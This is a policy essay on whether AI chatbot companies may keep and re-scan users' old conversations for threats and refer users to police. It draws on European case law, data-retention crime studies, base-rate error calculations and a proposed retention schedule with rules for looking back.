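Users can also object, for reasons connected with their own situation, when a company relies on legitimate interests to process their data. The company then has to stop unless it shows compelling grounds that outweigh theirs. For instance, a woman who has described her father's violence to a chatbot might not want software searching those chats for threats. The company could reply that saving lives is a compelling reason, but before the scan it has no reason to think that her chats are relevant to anyone's safety. It could let her exclude or delete old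 chats that nobody has flagged, though some dangerous users would use the same option.

### Preventive measures and penalties

Whether a new rule is fair depends on what the company does to the user. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans retroactive penalties. It doesn't bind companies, but the European Court of Human Rights' test for what counts as a penalty is useful here. The court starts with whether the measure follows a criminal conviction. It also considers how national law classifies the measure, its nature and purpose, the procedure for imposing it, and its severity.

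*Case of Gardel v. France* (2009) allowed a new rule to cover an old offence. In October 2003 a French court sentenced Fabrice Gardel to 15 years in prison for raping a minor. In March 2004 France created a register of sex offenders, and in 2005 a police officer told Gardel that he was on it. He had to prove his address every six months and report any move within fifteen days, and he faced up to two years in prison if he didn't. The register could hold his details for thirty years.

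The Court held that this was not a penalty. The register existed mainly to stop people from reoffending and to help the police find them. If Gardel broke its rules, a court would have to judge that separately. The judges also thought the duty to report an address, even for thirty years, was not severe enough to count as punishment.

They still examined whether the register respected his private life, and found that it did because of its safeguards. France had notified him and would delete the data automatically when the period ended. It also let people on the register ask a prosecutor to remove them earlier, with two levels of appeal to a judge. So even if a preventive measure can be applied to past conduct, it may still be unlawful if it lacks protections like these.

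On the same day, the European Court of Human Rights decided *M. v. Germany*. In 1986 a German court had convicted a man of attempted murder and robbery and sentenced him to five years in prison, followed by preventive detention for as long as he remained dangerous. At the time, the law capped a first period of such detention at ten years. In 1998 parliament abolished the cap, even for people already detained, and in 2001 German courts refused to release him.

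The Court concluded that the detention was a penalty and that Germany had increased it retroactively, and it awarded the man €50,000. The German government had argued that the detention was not a penalty because its purpose was to protect the public, not to punish guilt, but the judges looked at how it worked in practice. Germany held these people in ordinary prisons, in separate wings, with small privileges such as wearing their own clothes. It offered them little special help to become less dangerous, and after 1998 the detention had no maximum length.

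The judgment also mentions a 2008 decision by France's Constitutional Council on a new form of preventive detention. The Council ruled that the detention was not a penalty, but that courts still could not order it retroactively, notably because it had no fixed end. Applying a harsh measure to the past can therefore be unfair even if the measure is not classed as a penalty.

A suspension in sport is a closer parallel to an account ban. *Article 7 European Convention on Human Rights*, a guide to the case law, lists the suspension of the football official Michel Platini among the measures that judges did not treat as penalties. An AI company could cite that case to argue that a ban is only discipline by a private organisation. That would answer a claim under Article 7 without showing that the ban was fair.

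*M. v. Germany* suggests looking at what a ban achieves. A ban protects people when the user is doing harm through the account, for example by running a scam. It protects them less when the danger is what the user may do offline, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker got around a ban by using a second account. A harmless user who wrote something alarming could also lose years of saved work. Calling a permanent ban over old chats a safety measure doesn't make it preventive if the company offers no review.

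Like the French register, a referral to the police has a preventive purpose. But Gardel was on the register because a court had convicted him of a serious crime, so he had the safeguard of a trial first. A user whom a company refers may have committed no crime, and only the company's staff have judged the evidence.

### Old videos on YouTube

For years, YouTube has distinguished between applying a new rule to old material and punishing the person who posted it. It announced a stricter hate speech policy in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (June 2019). The new rules covered, for example, videos justifying discrimination by claiming that one race is superior, and videos denying that a school shooting happened.

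YouTube's *FAQs* about the change explained that it would remove offending videos uploaded before the announcement without giving the uploader a strike, but later uploads would bring one. A strike is a formal mark against a channel, and under YouTube's *Violent or graphic content policies*, three within 90 days can end the channel. YouTube would notify uploaders, who could appeal. The one large exception was that YouTube would terminate channels "dedicated to violating these policies", so some people lost their entire channels under new rules.

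YouTube later said its removals had risen partly because it was taking down older comments, videos and channels that it had previously permitted. It also mistakenly removed videos with historical and educational value. NDTV reported that these were clips of Hitler's speeches and videos explaining the dangers of white supremacy. The owners could at least see that their videos were gone, and appeal.

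YouTube used the same approach in November 2025, when it tightened its rules on online gambling and on video games that show torture or mass killings. It could remove older videos or limit them to adults, but it would not give their uploaders strikes, according to SBC News' *YouTube tightens controls* (2025). YouTube also encouraged people to trim or blur their old videos before the rules took effect.

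YouTube has not always applied new rules to old videos. Its log of policy changes shows that its ban on false claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 American presidential election covered only videos uploaded on or after 9 December 2020. PC Gamer's *YouTube eases restrictions on violent content in game related videos* reports that when YouTube loosened its age limits on violent games in 2019, the change also applied only to new uploads. By contrast, if a penalty is reduced after someone commits an offence, EU criminal law applies the lighter penalty.

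Only part of this practice suits a chatbot. Removing an old video ends a harm that would otherwise continue, because the public can still watch it. Normally only the user sees an old chat, so deleting it protects no one. Withholding the strike is the useful part, because it lets a company act on old material without counting it as a violation.

### Consequences after a re-scan

Whether it is fair to act on an old chat under a new rule depends on how well the action protects someone now and how much it harms a user who turns out to pose no danger. A company needs good evidence of a present danger before it risks a police visit, which can do serious harm. Weaker evidence is enough for a message offering help, since the message does little harm.

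| Consequence | Protective or punitive | What it would need to be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Support message, such as the number of a crisis line | Protective | A reason to think the problem continues; discreet wording, since other people may share the account |
| Closer monitoring of new chats | Mainly protective, but intrusive, and the user may not know of it | Signs of a continuing danger; a fixed end; a review before any extension |
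| Feature limit, such as switching off image generation | Protective if the feature could add to the danger; otherwise punitive | A limit that matches the danger; notice and reasons; an appeal; an end date |
| Ban | Mostly punitive, unless the account itself is doing harm | A breach of the rules in force when the user wrote, or a present danger that a ban would reduce; notice, reasons and an appeal; a chance to download saved work |
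| Referral to the police | Protective in purpose, but possibly severe in effect | Evidence of a present threat to life; a decision by a trained person; disclosure of only what the police need; notice to the user once this is safe |

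## Whether old conversations help prevent harm, and at what rate of error

Before a company reports someone to the police over an old message, it needs to know roughly how often such messages point to a real danger. The longest experience with searching old records comes from telephone and internet data. European countries have stored this data, stopped storing it and in some cases started again, so researchers could look for changes in crime and in the number of crimes solved.

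### German clearance rates with and without retention

From 2008, a German law required phone and internet companies to keep traffic data for six months. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down in March 2010, and the Federal Office of Justice then asked criminologists at a Max Planck Institute in Freiburg whether the change had left the public less protected. Albrecht, Brunst and colleagues published the results in July 2011, in the expanded second version of *Schutzlücken durch Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung*.

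They mainly measured the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. They tracked it for different offences from 1987 to 2010 and compared Germany with Austria and with Switzerland, which had stored such data for about ten years. They also interviewed investigators, prosecutors and judges, and checked individual cases that the police had cited as evidence of harm.

The researchers found no change in clearance rates that they could link to retention. Even in 2008, when stored data was generally available, the police did not solve noticeably more crimes of any type than in the years before and after. Swiss police didn't solve systematically more crimes than German police either. The case files also gave little support to the police's position. *Schutzlücken nach dem Wegfall der Vorratsdatenspeicherung* (Albrecht, 2012), in a summary for the German parliament, discusses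 five killings in Germany that the federal police had listed. Three had led to convictions within a year. In the fourth, investigators had the stored data from the beginning, and it could not have helped them further. The researchers could not trace the course of the fifth.

This is good evidence against a large general effect, but national statistics can't rule out a small one, such as the data helping to stop three shootings. Police record millions of crimes a year and request traffic data in few of them, so, as Albrecht acknowledges, only a drastic fall in clearance rates would have been visible. A controlled experiment was impossible. The constitutional court had also restricted access to the stored data while it considered the case, which almost entirely blocked the use of the data for internet crimes.

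Investigators were much more positive. Those interviewed came from every type of police department. They considered old traffic data indispensable and generally wanted six months of it. In the English version of the Max Planck Institute's conclusions (2022), police describe at least two cases in which they failed to avert a specific threat to someone's life because a request for data had been refused. In several others, they could not identify people who had threatened rampages or other violence online. In those cases, the police already knew about the threat but lacked a name. An AI company that finds a threat usually has the user's account details too, so these cases support keeping flagged users' account details more than searching everyone's old chats.

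The investigators also saw less need for stored data in preventing crimes than in solving them. For prevention, they considered current and future traffic data far more important. This is one of the more relevant findings for AI companies, because the case for re-scanning old conversations is mostly about prevention.

In 2012 the magazine *Der Spiegel* suggested that the study's researchers had given the justice ministry the answer it wanted. The Max Planck Institute denied this in *Empirische Studie des Max-Planck-Instituts für ausländisches und internationales Strafrecht* (2012). Opponents of retention have sometimes overstated their case too. *Study*, a press release by Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament who campaigned against retention, is headed "Data retention has no impact on crime". The parliamentary researchers it cites had concluded only that they could not establish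 a direct correlation. Breyer notes that Germany's clearance rate rose from 55 per cent in 2011 to 58 per cent in 2018 without retention, but much else about crime and policing changed in those years.

### Which crimes depend on stored records

Dupont, Cilli and colleagues looked at individual investigations instead of national statistics in the European Commission's *Study on the retention of electronic communications non-content data* (2020). They surveyed police forces, prosecutors and telecommunications companies in ten EU countries, received 34 complete replies from the authorities and 13 from companies, and carried out 47 interviews. Many of the people they approached refused to take part, and they warn that their sample is not representative.

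Data counted as decisive if the authorities would have had to drop the case without it. Investigators of cybercrime and child sexual exploitation often said it was decisive in more than three quarters of their cases, and some in Portugal, France and Slovenia said almost all their cases required it. Investigators of theft and armed robbery gave lower figures. Investigators also used the data to check alibis and rule out suspects. All these figures are estimates by people who want to keep their access to the data.

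Still, old chats are likely to be more useful against fraud and hacking than against violence, although preventing violence is the usual reason given for searching them. When someone commits a crime through a communications service, the records may be the only trace. If someone uses ChatGPT to help run a romance scam, for example, OpenAI's logs may be the best evidence of how it worked. Someone planning a shooting may mention it to a chatbot, but may also leave other evidence by telling friends, buying a gun or posting a video.

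### Crime rates after retention laws

The strongest evidence for retention is the study of crime rates that suggested a deterrent effect. An earlier version, *Crime Prevention Effects of Data Retention Policies* (Maennig and Wilhelm, 2023), used data from 147 regions in 12 European countries. Governments introduced retention at different times, so the two economists could compare regions that already had it with regions that did not have it yet.

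Two years after a retention law began, overall crime was about 8 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been, and property crime was lower by a similar amount. When countries abolished retention, overall crime rose by about 4 per cent and property crime by 8 or 9 per cent. Effects in both directions make coincidence less likely.

But the result depends on the statistical method. Under a standard method, retention laws appeared to *increase* crime slightly. Maennig and Wilhelm rejected that estimate because the method can give the wrong sign when countries adopt a law at different times and respond to it differently. Their explanation is sound, but a finding that reverses under another common method needs confirmation. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When they stopped adjusting for each region's existing trend, the estimated fall in overall crime after two years was 4 per cent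 instead of 8.

The study found no benefit for violent crime. But violent crime in the two groups of regions was already diverging before the laws began, so the comparison is unreliable and doesn't rule out an effect. The final version of the study, described in the University of Hamburg's *The Impact of Data Retention on Crime* (2026), also found no significant effect on violent crime. Maennig adds there that the effect on property crime may fade as offenders adapt.

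A burglar who knows that phone companies keep location data may decide against the burglary, but deterrence would probably work differently for chatbots. Someone planning an attack who knows that OpenAI searches old chats can stop mentioning the plan to ChatGPT. That person would be as dangerous as before, and OpenAI would have lost its chance of a warning.

### OpenAI's police referrals

OpenAI published its first substantial figure on 30 October 2026, reporting more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. A little over two referrals a day is a tiny number for a service of ChatGPT's size, which suggests that reviewers dismiss nearly everything the classifiers flag.

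The number of referrals doesn't show how often OpenAI is right to make one. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not break the number down by country or type of threat. It also did not disclose how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge. It did not indicate how old the conversations were, so nobody outside the company can tell whether any referral came from re-reviewing an old conversation.

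OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a farmer in Brazil accused of discussing with ChatGPT, over two months, how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and forbade him to approach his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

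If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the missing replies could show whether the man was making plans or taking part in a story that the chatbot helped to write. The case also shows why errors are hard to measure. If a reported user never attacks anyone, the police may have prevented an attack, or the user may never have intended one.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not said which figures it will include or committed to counting mistaken referrals. To judge its accuracy, outsiders would need to know at least how many accounts the classifiers flagged, how many of those the reviewers reported, and what the police found.

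Some of OpenAI's newer measures restrict users without involving the police. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. Wrongly ended conversations and wrongful suspensions will be more common than mistaken referrals to the police because no person needs to approve each decision, but they will usually do much less harm.

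### Reports of child abuse material

The numbers are far better for suspected child sexual abuse material. American technology companies report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards cases linked to Germany to the country's federal police, the BKA.

In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 of these reports, nearly four times as many as in 2020. Of these, 106,353 were criminally relevant under German law and the other 48 per cent were not, according to a joint press release by the interior ministry, the police and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). In 2023 about half were irrelevant: a document of the German parliament, the Bundestag, lists 89,336 relevant reports out of about 180,000. According to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), the share of irrelevant reports had hardly changed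 by June 2026, when the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day.

heise's *Sexual abuse* quotes the head of the BKA, Holger Münch, as saying that the 2024 reports led it to pass cases to state authorities about 16,000 times. That is about 8 per cent of the number of reports, but the share of reports that were useful could be higher, because one case can combine many reports about the same person. Münch also said that 75 per cent of leads identified a suspect, and he expected 95 per cent if internet providers had to keep IP addresses for three months. His forecast is a specific estimate of the benefit of a short retention period, but he was arguing for the law.

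The BKA has made such a forecast before and been wrong. It warned that reports would fall drastically when the EU's exemption for scanning private messages lapsed in April 2026. They fell slightly, and the BKA could not specifically link the fall to the end of the exemption. Meister concludes that the exemption was unnecessary, but the largest companies kept scanning after it lapsed, so the figures can't show what would happen if scanning stopped.

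These reports are the nearest large-scale comparison to referrals of chatbot users, but they differ in several ways:

- A report that is irrelevant in Germany is not necessarily a classifier's mistake. The image may be illegal in the United States or break the company's rules.
- Companies find many of these images by matching them against known ones. A threat has no such reference copy, and the same sentence may be a joke, a line from a novel or a plan.
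- Possessing the image is usually a crime in itself, so the police can check a report by looking at it. They can't check whether a threat is serious without finding out about the person who wrote it.
- The German figures count only what companies reported, so they don't show how much the companies missed.

The second and third differences suggest that threats are harder to judge than images. But OpenAI's trained staff consider each referral and make about 200 a quarter, while NCMEC sends the BKA that many reports in less than a day. OpenAI's error rate could be higher or lower than the German one.

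### An invented example

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless people if real threats are rare enough. The following numbers are invented to show how this works.

Suppose a company re-scans the stored conversations of one billion accounts, of which 1,000 contain a real threat to someone's life. Its classifier detects 90 per cent of the real threats and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless accounts. A second company re-reviews 100,000 accounts it flagged for violent content in the past year, of which 500 contain a real threat. Its reviewers also detect 90 per cent of the real threats, but they wrongly select 5 per cent of the harmless accounts.

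| | Re-scan of all accounts | Re-review of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts examined | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Real threats among them | 1,000 | 500 |
| Real threats found | 900 | 450 |
| Real threats missed | 100 | 50 |
| Harmless accounts selected | about 1,000,000 | 4,975 |
| Share of selected accounts that are real threats | 0.09% | 8.3% |

About one in 1,100 accounts selected by the re-scan is a real threat, compared with one in twelve selected by the re-review, even though the re-scan's false alarm rate is fifty times lower.

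The difference comes from the base rate, the share of real threats among the accounts before anyone looks. It is one in a million in the re-scan and one in 200 in the re-review. The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds that a selected account is a real threat = odds before the search × (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The re-scan starts with odds of about one to a million, and the search multiplies them by 900 (90 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent), to about one to 1,100. The re-review ends with better odds, about one to 11, because it starts at one to 199, even though its search multiplies them by only 18. To match the re-review, the re-scan would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000, a hundred times lower than the one assumed here.

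The assumed rate of 0.1 per cent is already demanding. Anthropic has published figures for a related tool, classifiers that stop Claude from helping people to make weapons of mass destruction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that they made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic, and in January 2026 Anthropic announced a version that refused 0.05 per cent. Those classifiers detect requests for particular kinds of dangerous knowledge, which is probably easier than telling whether an angry person means what they write.

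Reviewers would read the flagged chats before the company sent any names to the police. At five minutes each, the re-scan's million accounts would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for more than forty people. The re-review would take one person about eleven weeks. Suppose the reviewers dismiss 99 per cent of the false alarms and keep 90 per cent of the real threats. The re-scan would end with 810 real threats among about 10,800 referrals, so more than nine in ten referrals would still be mistaken. The re-review would end with 405 real threats among 455 referrals. In practice both results would be worse, because reviewers read the same words as the classifier and may make the same mistakes.

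The re-scan in the example finds 450 more real threats, and supporters have a serious argument that it would save some lives. But the company would also wrongly flag about 2,200 more people for each additional threat it found, which would be hard to defend if police visited many of them.

The share of the re-scan's flags that are correct depends heavily on how many accounts contain a real threat, which nobody knows. If 10,000 accounts in the billion contained one instead of 1,000, that share would rise from 0.09 to about 0.9 per cent. A company can also raise it by searching a smaller group where real threats are more common, such as accounts linked to users it has already banned for violence.

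### What age adds

Some of the old threats that the example treats as current may have lapsed. If half of the 450 threats found in the re-review came from people who had since calmed down, only 225 of the 5,425 selected accounts, or about 4 per cent, would belong to someone still dangerous. Other people may already have carried out their threats. Their chats could help convict them or explain the attack, but it would be too late to prevent it.

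An old threat can also be easier to judge than a new one, because the reviewer can see what the user wrote afterward. If a user wrote in May about killing a colleague and then spent months asking for recipes and help with job applications, the reviewer has some reason to think the danger has passed.

Police mostly request telephone and internet data that is only months old. Dupont and colleagues obtained detailed statistics from two countries. In Germany, where companies kept data only for their own purposes, 63 per cent of requests in 2017 were for data less than a month old and 84 per cent for data less than six months old. In Estonia, where the law required companies to keep data for a year, 62 per cent of requests in 2018 were for data up to six months old.

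However, the Estonian figures don't fall steadily as the data gets older. Data between nine and twelve months old made up 26 per cent of requests, more than twice the share for data between six and nine months old. Some investigators may have hurried to request this data before companies deleted it, in which case the retention limit partly caused the pattern that people later use to justify the limit.

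The usefulness of old records depends greatly on the type of crime. German investigators of theft and robbery told Dupont and colleagues that short storage was not a serious problem, because victims usually notice the crime within 24 hours. But in one cyberattack, the intruders stayed in a computer system for two years before activating their ransomware. Threats of violence may follow a different pattern from either. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the age of the messages in referrals that police later judged serious.

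### People who stop asking

People sometimes stop writing or looking things up when they know that others may read their words, which researchers call a chilling effect. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, studied visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism. Visits dropped immediately after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much American intelligence agencies were monitoring online, and the longer-term trend turned downwards. Reading about terrorism is legal, so many of the people who stayed away were probably students, journalists or merely curious. Changes in the news may explain part of the fall.

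A 2008 survey about the German retention law found a similar reluctance. The polling company Forsa asked about 1,000 people whether the law would stop them from contacting a marriage counsellor, psychotherapist or drug advice service by phone or email if they needed help. About half thought it would. Opponents of the law paid for the survey, and people don't always do what they tell pollsters. Still, many users now discuss their marriages, mental health and drug use with chatbots.

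*It's only a computer* (Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment closer still to chatbot use, in which people talked about themselves to an early conversational program, a virtual interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was automatic and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automatic were less afraid to reveal things about themselves and showed more sadness. This suggests that some chatbot users would hold back if they expected a reviewer to read their words, though the participants were imagining someone listening at that moment, not a search months later.

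If people avoid a chatbot because they fear a referral, those with violent or suicidal thoughts may lose a place where they might have calmed down or found out where to get help. Re-scanning old messages could have a larger effect than scanning new ones, because users can't adjust what they have already written. They can only delete it or be more careful about everything they write in future. None of these studies measured how many people would react this way, so they establish that the harm is real but not how large it is.

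People also use stored data in ways that nobody planned. EFF reports that British local authorities used powers meant for serious crime to investigate truancy, littering and dog fouling, and that an Irish police officer used the country's retention system to get an ex-partner's phone records. These are individual cases collected by a campaign group, so they don't show how common such abuse is.

Deleting records early can harm privacy too. German investigators told the Max Planck researchers that, without old traffic data, they sometimes intercepted the content of people's calls instead. They also requested data sooner, before they had narrowed down their suspects. The researchers could not say how often this happened.

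### Mistaken reports to the police

A false alarm can do lasting harm even when the police handle it well. The *New York Times* article *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (Hill, 2022) describes a father in San Francisco whose son had a swollen groin. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, and his phone copied them to Google's servers. Google flagged them as child abuse material, closed his account and reported him. The police searched his Google data, including his messages and location history, and concluded that he had committed no crime. Google still refused to restore the account, so he lost years of emails and family photographs.

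The police don't always correct mistakes. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) reports that the BKA accused a web hosting company of spreading child abuse material because of two legal YouTube videos, apparently including a 1988 documentary about the film composer Hans Zimmer. Officers had evidently not watched the videos, and the BKA admitted the error only after journalists asked. An AI company therefore can't assume that the police will sort out the doubtful cases it reports.

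The worst outcome is that officers arrive expecting violence and kill someone. In Wichita, Kansas, in 2017, a hoax caller claimed to have shot his father and taken hostages, and gave the address of Andrew Finch, who had no connection to the call. A police officer shot and killed Finch, who was unarmed, on his doorstep. A referral based on an old chat should be less dangerous than such a call because it doesn't describe an emergency in progress. If the company tells the police how old the message is, they have time to find out who the person is before they visit.

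## A worked set of retention and re-scanning rules

No law or regulator specifies exactly how long an AI company should keep a chat or when it may search an old one, so the company has to write those rules itself and be ready to defend them. The rules below are a proposal for a large consumer chatbot. They are based on the European courts' tests for governments where those tests suit a company, and otherwise on the evidence about age and error rates.

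### Choosing a period

The GDPR's storage limitation rule doesn't specify a number of days. One way to choose a number is to compare the expected benefit of keeping a log for another month with the drawbacks, which include the risk of theft and misuse and people's reluctance to write freely. The benefit usually falls as the log gets older, while the drawbacks stay roughly the same from month to month. The company should delete the log when the drawbacks of keeping it another month would outweigh the benefit.

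Suppose storing the log of a flagged threat costs one unit a month. The log's benefit starts at eight units a month and halves every three months. These numbers are invented.

| Age of the log | Benefit per month | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| New | 8 | 1 |
| 3 months | 4 | 1 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 |
| 9 months | 1 | 1 |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 1 |

The benefit falls to the level of the cost after nine months, so the company should delete the log then. When the benefit halves at a steady rate, a short formula gives the answer:

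retention period = time the benefit takes to halve × log₂(starting benefit ÷ cost)

The logarithm is the number of times the benefit can halve before it equals the cost. A benefit that starts at eight times the cost and halves every three months will equal the cost after three halvings, or nine months. If the benefit starts smaller than the cost, the company shouldn't keep the log at all.

It would be a mistake to keep logs for as long as their total benefits exceed their total harms, because a company would then keep them after further storage had begun to do more harm than good. In the example, deleting the log at nine months brings a net gain of about 21 units, while keeping it for two years brings about 10. The last fifteen months lose about half the gain, yet the company could truthfully report that its two-year store had done more good than harm.

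The period depends more on how fast the benefit falls than on its starting size. If the starting benefit is sixteen units, the period grows from nine months to twelve. If the benefit takes six months to halve instead of three, the period doubles to eighteen months. A company can measure the decline by recording the age of the messages reviewers needed for each referral that police judged serious.

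The benefit of keeping logs may not halve at a steady rate, judging by the German police requests that Dupont and colleagues counted. If requests are a fair guide to benefit, the share of requests for data less than a month old implies that the benefit halves about every three weeks, while the share for data less than six months old implies about every ten weeks. The benefit apparently falls quickly at first and then more slowly. A company with a similar pattern would do better to delete most logs early and keep a small, well-chosen group for much longer.

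The harm to privacy is harder to measure because people disagree about what privacy is worth, but customers' behavior gives some evidence of it. Businesses avoided Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's 30-day rule. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. Ordinary users have less bargaining power and rarely read the terms, so a company can easily underestimate how much storage harms them.

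The benefit should include only what the company would lose by deleting the log. If the company would catch the same attacker from flagged chats alone, storing everyone else's chats adds no benefit. This is another form of the necessity step in the proportionality test.

### A retention schedule

| Type of log | Period | End date | Legal test or finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats, which nobody has flagged and the user has not chosen to save | 30 days after the last message | Automatic deletion on day 30, and from backups by day 60 | Storage limitation; these users have no link to a threat |
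| History the user chooses to keep | As long as the user wants it | When the user deletes it, or after two years without a sign-in and two warnings | Consent; purpose limitation |
| Deleted chats | Only the time erasure takes | Day 30 after the user's request, and day 60 for backups | The right to erasure |
| Flagged chats | 90 days if no person has reviewed the flag; 12 months after a decision against the user | Deletion at 12 months, unless a review finds a continuing threat to life; never more than 24 months | Different periods for different data; periodic review; Canadian rules on decisions |
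| Classifier scores | The same as the chat | The day the company deletes the chat | Data minimisation; nobody can check a score without its chat |
| Legal holds | As long as the court requires | 30 days after the hold ends, with a review every six months until then | The GDPR's exception for legal claims |

Thirty days is a short limit for ordinary chats, but OpenAI and Anthropic both chose it for business logs that they check for misuse. A company that finds thirty days long enough for that purpose would struggle to show that it needs longer for people's personal conversations. OpenAI allows itself to keep business logs longer where this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". Under the proposed schedule, a company could keep a chat longer only if it had been flagged, and that chat would then get its own end date.

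A 30-day limit will destroy some useful evidence of slow misuse. The company can reduce the loss by preserving whatever it still holds from linked accounts as soon as it flags one of them.

When users open an account, the company should ask whether they want to save their chat history. Most would probably say yes. After 30 days, the company should treat saved chats as the user's own archive, and its staff and classifiers should not examine them except under the rules for reviewing old chats. Otherwise, users who saved their chats only to reread them would also be giving the company years of conversations to search.

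If a reviewer dismisses a flag, the chat returns to its original retention period. The invented calculation gave nine months for a flagged threat, but the schedule allows twelve because British Columbia and Quebec require companies to keep information used to make a decision about someone for at least one year. In Quebec the year runs from the decision, as the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation Report PIPA2026 IR 01* (2026) explains. For the last three months, the company could lock the chat so that staff can open it only for an appeal or a request from the user.

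Deleting flags after 90 days if nobody has reviewed them is riskier, because a company with a backlog could lose a real warning. But a classifier's score alone is weak evidence of danger, and the deadline gives the company a reason to hire enough reviewers.

A company could apply the Canadian report's conditions for archived training data to data under a legal hold. The federal privacy commissioner accepted that OpenAI might keep a locked archive of old training data if it uses the archive only for its stated purpose, moves data there as soon as it no longer needs it for developing models, continues to respect people's rights over the data, and regularly checks whether each dataset is still necessary. However, a user's request to erase data under a legal hold might have to wait until the hold ends.

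### Ten rules for looking back

The company would follow these rules whenever it wanted to apply a new standard or classifier to chats it already holds.

1. Look back only for serious physical harm, such as a planned killing or the sexual abuse of a child. The EU's Court of Justice allows greater intrusion only for more serious threats.
2. Re-review flagged cases before considering a re-scan. The necessity step favours the less intrusive measure, and in the invented error-rate example an account selected by the re-review was about ninety times as likely to be a real threat.
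3. Never extend a retention period so that a later re-scan can include more chats. In *Digi*, the Court of Justice held that a company must delete a copy when it has finished with its purpose, and hoping for a better classifier is a purpose that never finishes.
4. Test the error rate on a sample first. When the Court allowed France to screen connection data, it required reliable criteria.
5. Obtain approval from an independent body that can refuse the search or narrow it. The Court requires this before police open stored records, and the same body should examine any request that comes from a minister.
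6. Tell all users in advance that the company may search stored chats for threats to life, and announce each search when it is over. The GDPR requires notice before a company uses data for a new purpose, but a general notice doesn't tell an attacker when the search will happen.
7. Let a trained person decide each referral by asking whether the danger exists now. The French screening had to include an individual check of every positive result.
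8. Impose no penalty for conduct that the old rules allowed. This follows from non-retroactivity, and YouTube already withholds strikes from people whose old videos break a new rule. The company can still refer a user who seems dangerous now.
9. Delete the scores and copies of everyone the search clears, immediately. The EU requires the same of messaging companies that scan for child abuse material.
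10. Publish totals, including how many accounts the company searched, flagged and referred, how old the messages were, and how many referrals the police found groundless. The EU's scanning exemption requires companies to publish error rates, and OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals in a quarter can't be judged without them.

The restriction to physical harm excludes fraud and hacking, where old records seem to be most useful. The company can still catch active fraudsters through their new messages, but it would miss some criminals who stopped using the service before anyone noticed them.

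### Testing on a sample

A random sample can show how often a classifier wrongly flags harmless people. Suppose the company draws 100,000 accounts, removes the names and runs the classifier. At the 0.1 per cent false alarm rate assumed in the earlier example, it would flag about 100 of them. Reviewers could read those in a day or two, and their estimate of the false alarm rate would be accurate to within about a fifth.

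The lower the false alarm rate a company wants to confirm, the more harmless accounts it has to test. The re-scan in that example needed a rate of about one in 100,000 to do as well as the re-review. To be 95 per cent confident that the classifier meets that rate, the company would have to run it on about 300,000 harmless accounts without a false alarm.

Random samples can't show how many real threats the classifier misses. If one account in a million contains a threat, a sample of 100,000 will usually contain none. The company would have to test the classifier on old cases that the police confirmed as serious and that its engineers had kept out of the classifier's training. If the classifier found 45 out of 50 such cases, the true detection rate would probably lie between 78 and 97 per cent. Even that range could be too optimistic, because somebody had already caught these 50 people, and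 people nobody caught may be harder to detect.

Before they see the results, the company and the approving body should agree on a limit, such as no more than one mistaken referral for each real threat. In the invented example, the re-review would pass, with about 50 mistaken referrals and 405 real threats, but the re-scan would fail, with about twelve mistaken referrals for each real threat.

Companies have begun to publish similar tests. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) released a model card (a document describing how a model performs) for its classifier of child sexual abuse images. The card covers results in live use, differences between demographic groups and known limitations. A classifier for threats needs a model card even more, because reviewers often can't tell from the words alone whether the classifier was right.

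### Stricter and looser versions

Reasonable people could accept the general approach and still want different rules.

| Proposed rule | Stricter version | Looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete ordinary chats after 30 days | Privacy groups such as EDRi would probably prefer deletion within 72 hours, which Google already manages for temporary chats | Police and safety teams that track linked accounts would want six months |
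| Keep flagged chats for 12 months after a decision | Users who think the company misjudged them would want no extension beyond that | Bereaved families would want about three years, to leave time to discover a chat and sue |
| Look back only for serious physical harm | Civil-liberties groups might require a named victim or a definite plan | Victims of scams would add large-scale fraud |
| Re-review before any re-scan | People who think every search needs a link to suspicion would ban general re-scans | Relatives of someone killed by a user nobody had flagged would want a re-scan as soon as a better classifier exists |
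| Independent approval | Lawmakers who distrust both companies and ministers would require a judge | Companies would prefer an internal board that reports to a regulator afterwards, because it is faster |
| General notice in advance | Privacy advocates would want a personal warning and 30 days to delete old chats | Police would prefer notice only after the search, so that attackers can't delete evidence |
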